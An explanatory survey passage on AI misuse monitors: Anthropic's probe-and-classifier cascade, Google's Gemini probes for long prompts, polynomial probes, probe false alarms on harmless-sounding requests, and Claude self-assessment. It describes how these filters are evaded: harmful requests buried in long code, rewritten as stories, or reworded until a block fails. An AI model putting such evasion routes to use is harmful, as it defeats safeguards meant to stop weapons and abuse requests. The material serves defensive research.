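In the experiment, averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave a lower attack success rate than any other pair, including the two separate classifiers, which cost more to run. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores also correlated less with Haiku's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, which makes every pair look slightly better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

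A likely reason is that the separate classifiers interpret the text from scratch, while the probe starts from the guarded model's interpretation. A disguise that confuses a small classifier may leave clear evidence in the activations of a larger model that has decoded it. The way the classifiers are combined also matters. In the spam test, the combined filter flagged a message whenever any one of its filters did, so it accumulated all their false alarms. Averaging gives a single score, and the operator can set its threshold to keep the refusal rate at 0.1 percent.

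### The production system

In the final design, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier based on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A plain cascade would use only the classifier's score at this stage.

The table compares this design with the three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

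| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

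The final system improves most clearly on computation, needing about 40 times less than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Its refusal rate was 0.05 percent over a month of real traffic in December 2025, during which it scored exchanges without blocking any. That rate is far below the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 classifiers added, but two systems in the table refused even less.

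Human testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. The rate of serious vulnerabilities is the lowest in the table, but it rests on a single find. If the system were only as robust as the old pair of classifiers, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and there would still be a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The test provides even weaker evidence that the system is more robust than the exchange classifier. The guarded models also differed between tests. The results do support the claim that a probe can take over most of the screening without an obvious loss of robustness.

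The hours of human effort spent attacking a classifier may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Participants in the bounty for the cascade without a probe found no attack that worked on every question, but experts outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic later built an automated attack system and compared it with the bounties the company had run on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The system matched or beat the best human submission on each of the eight questions for every generation, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

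### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind encountered the averaging problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on short harmful requests hidden before, after or between large collections of program code. The test also included harmless long prompts, made in much the same way, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

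The mean linear probe missed 99 percent of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight each token deserves, did little better, because even small weights add up over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The probe the team eventually selected computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j\,v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j}$$

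Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. A small neural network first processes the activations, and the probe then uses ten such sets of scores and weights, so the probe is no longer linear.

The table shows the error rates of some of the probes and of two versions of Gemini prompted to act as classifiers. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story.

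| Filter | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99% | 70% | 48% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 14% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 88% | 2% | 43% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55% | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6% | 9% | 21% |

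The moving-average linear probe raises many false alarms, though it otherwise looks like the most robust filter in the table. It flagged 14 percent of the long harmless prompts and 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Taking a maximum over a long text gives a probe many chances to err. If each harmless stretch of text had a one-in-ten-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with a million such stretches would still set off the filter about 10 percent of the time. The selected probe reduces such errors by making each local score more reliable.

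An attention probe trained on long prompts also solved the problem, missing only 1 percent of long attacks, but training it was 22 times as expensive. The original attention probe therefore failed because of its training data, not a lack of capacity.

None of the designs detected the rewritten attacks well. The selected probe missed twice as many of them as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that a general language model is better at detecting attacks whose disguise depends on following a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the filter. A larger prompted model wasn't always a better detector. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks of every kind than Flash but also raised fewer false alarms of every kind, so the two mostly differ in how readily they flag a prompt.

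In Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes only the rest to Gemini. Passing on 8 percent of prompts gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A cascade could also beat Gemini Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the margins of error overlap so much that the gain in accuracy is uncertain. Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini services.

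### Do more expressive probes help?

A linear probe adds up evidence from each activation separately. It can't represent a case where two activations signal harm only when they occur together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added terms for such combinations. If $h$ is the average list of activations for a prompt, the simplest extension is

$$s(h)=b+\sum_i w_i\,h_i+\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,h_i\,h_j$$

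Their full probe includes terms up to products of five activations. They trained these terms one order at a time, building on the lower orders already trained, so an operator can stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute more terms only for doubtful prompts. They tested the probe on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many deliberately disguised prompts. The table shows F1 scores.

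| Guarded model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.5% |

The added terms gained at most 1.4 points, though for some models and categories of harm, accuracy improved by as much as 10 percent. With Qwen3, the polynomial probe led by 1.9 points on held-out data from the training set but by almost nothing on the separate test set, so some of what it learned didn't carry over. These scores measure accuracy on a fixed set of prompts. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test the probes against attacks, and the extra terms could make a probe either easier or harder to fool.

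Together with the Gemini results, this suggests that how a probe combines tokens matters more than its capacity to combine activations. The underlying network has already done most of the nonlinear computation, but that computation can't help if the probe then averages a harmful sentence with a million tokens of code.

### Requests that only sound harmful

A probe might detect alarming words instead of harmful intent, which would make it little more than a keyword list. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

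On new kinds of XSTest prompt, the probes had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the probes were using more than vocabulary. Their advantage shrank on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, where they scored between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the text-only classifier.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged these shares of new prompts:

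- 59 to 81 percent of toxic requests
- 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful
- 0 to 3 percent of ordinary requests, such as one for tips on staying healthy.

An operator who tested only on ordinary requests would miss most false alarms, because these affect people whose work sounds dangerous. For example, Anthropic's probe flagged scientists' harmless questions more often than its separate classifiers did. A second classifier that interprets requests more accurately can clear many of these cases, which is another reason to pair the two.

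The figures probably overstate the problem for deployed probes, which learn from far more than 450 prompts and have carefully chosen thresholds. But a threshold can also miss harmful prompts. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts from OR-Bench.

The probes were more robust to changes in the model. Tsatsos applied them without retraining to later versions of each model, in which the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The AUROC hardly fell, and in several cases it rose. But false alarms increased in the versions trained on another model's reasoning, where the probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. An operator can therefore reuse a probe after such an update but has to recheck its threshold.

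### Letting the large model assess itself

A probe extracts one number from the guarded model's activations, while Anthropic's self-assessment method asks the same model for a judgement in words. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each of Claude's answers, a short hidden instruction asks Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also adds a one-sentence explanation. The system still holds its computations for the conversation in memory, so it doesn't have to process the text again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation below 2 percent.

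With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of potentially harmful conversations and 94 percent of high-priority ones at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A stronger classifier with written instructions labeled the harmful conversations, so the figures measure agreement with its labels, including any wrong ones.

In a test of four models, the share of harmful conversations flagged at the same false positive rate rose with model size, from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest, according to 凤凰网. The method also detected kinds of harm missing from its training data. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud, the model still flagged more than 80 percent of fraud cases. A probe that has learned only fixed categories would probably do worse.

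These results concern detection, and resistance to attack was much weaker. When Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent. Attackers could see which message had triggered the block and keep rewording it until a version got through. An attacker who has already persuaded the model to give a harmful answer may also have influenced the self-assessment that follows, whereas a linear probe can't follow instructions.

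Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, out of users' sight, and groups the flags by customer each night. Grouping makes a 1 percent false positive rate tolerable, though that rate would be far too high for blocking. If the errors were independent, a customer with 50 harmful conversations would collect about 39 flags, while one with 50 harmless conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of collecting at most one. Customers whose harmless work often sounds dangerous would collect more. One investigation found over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.
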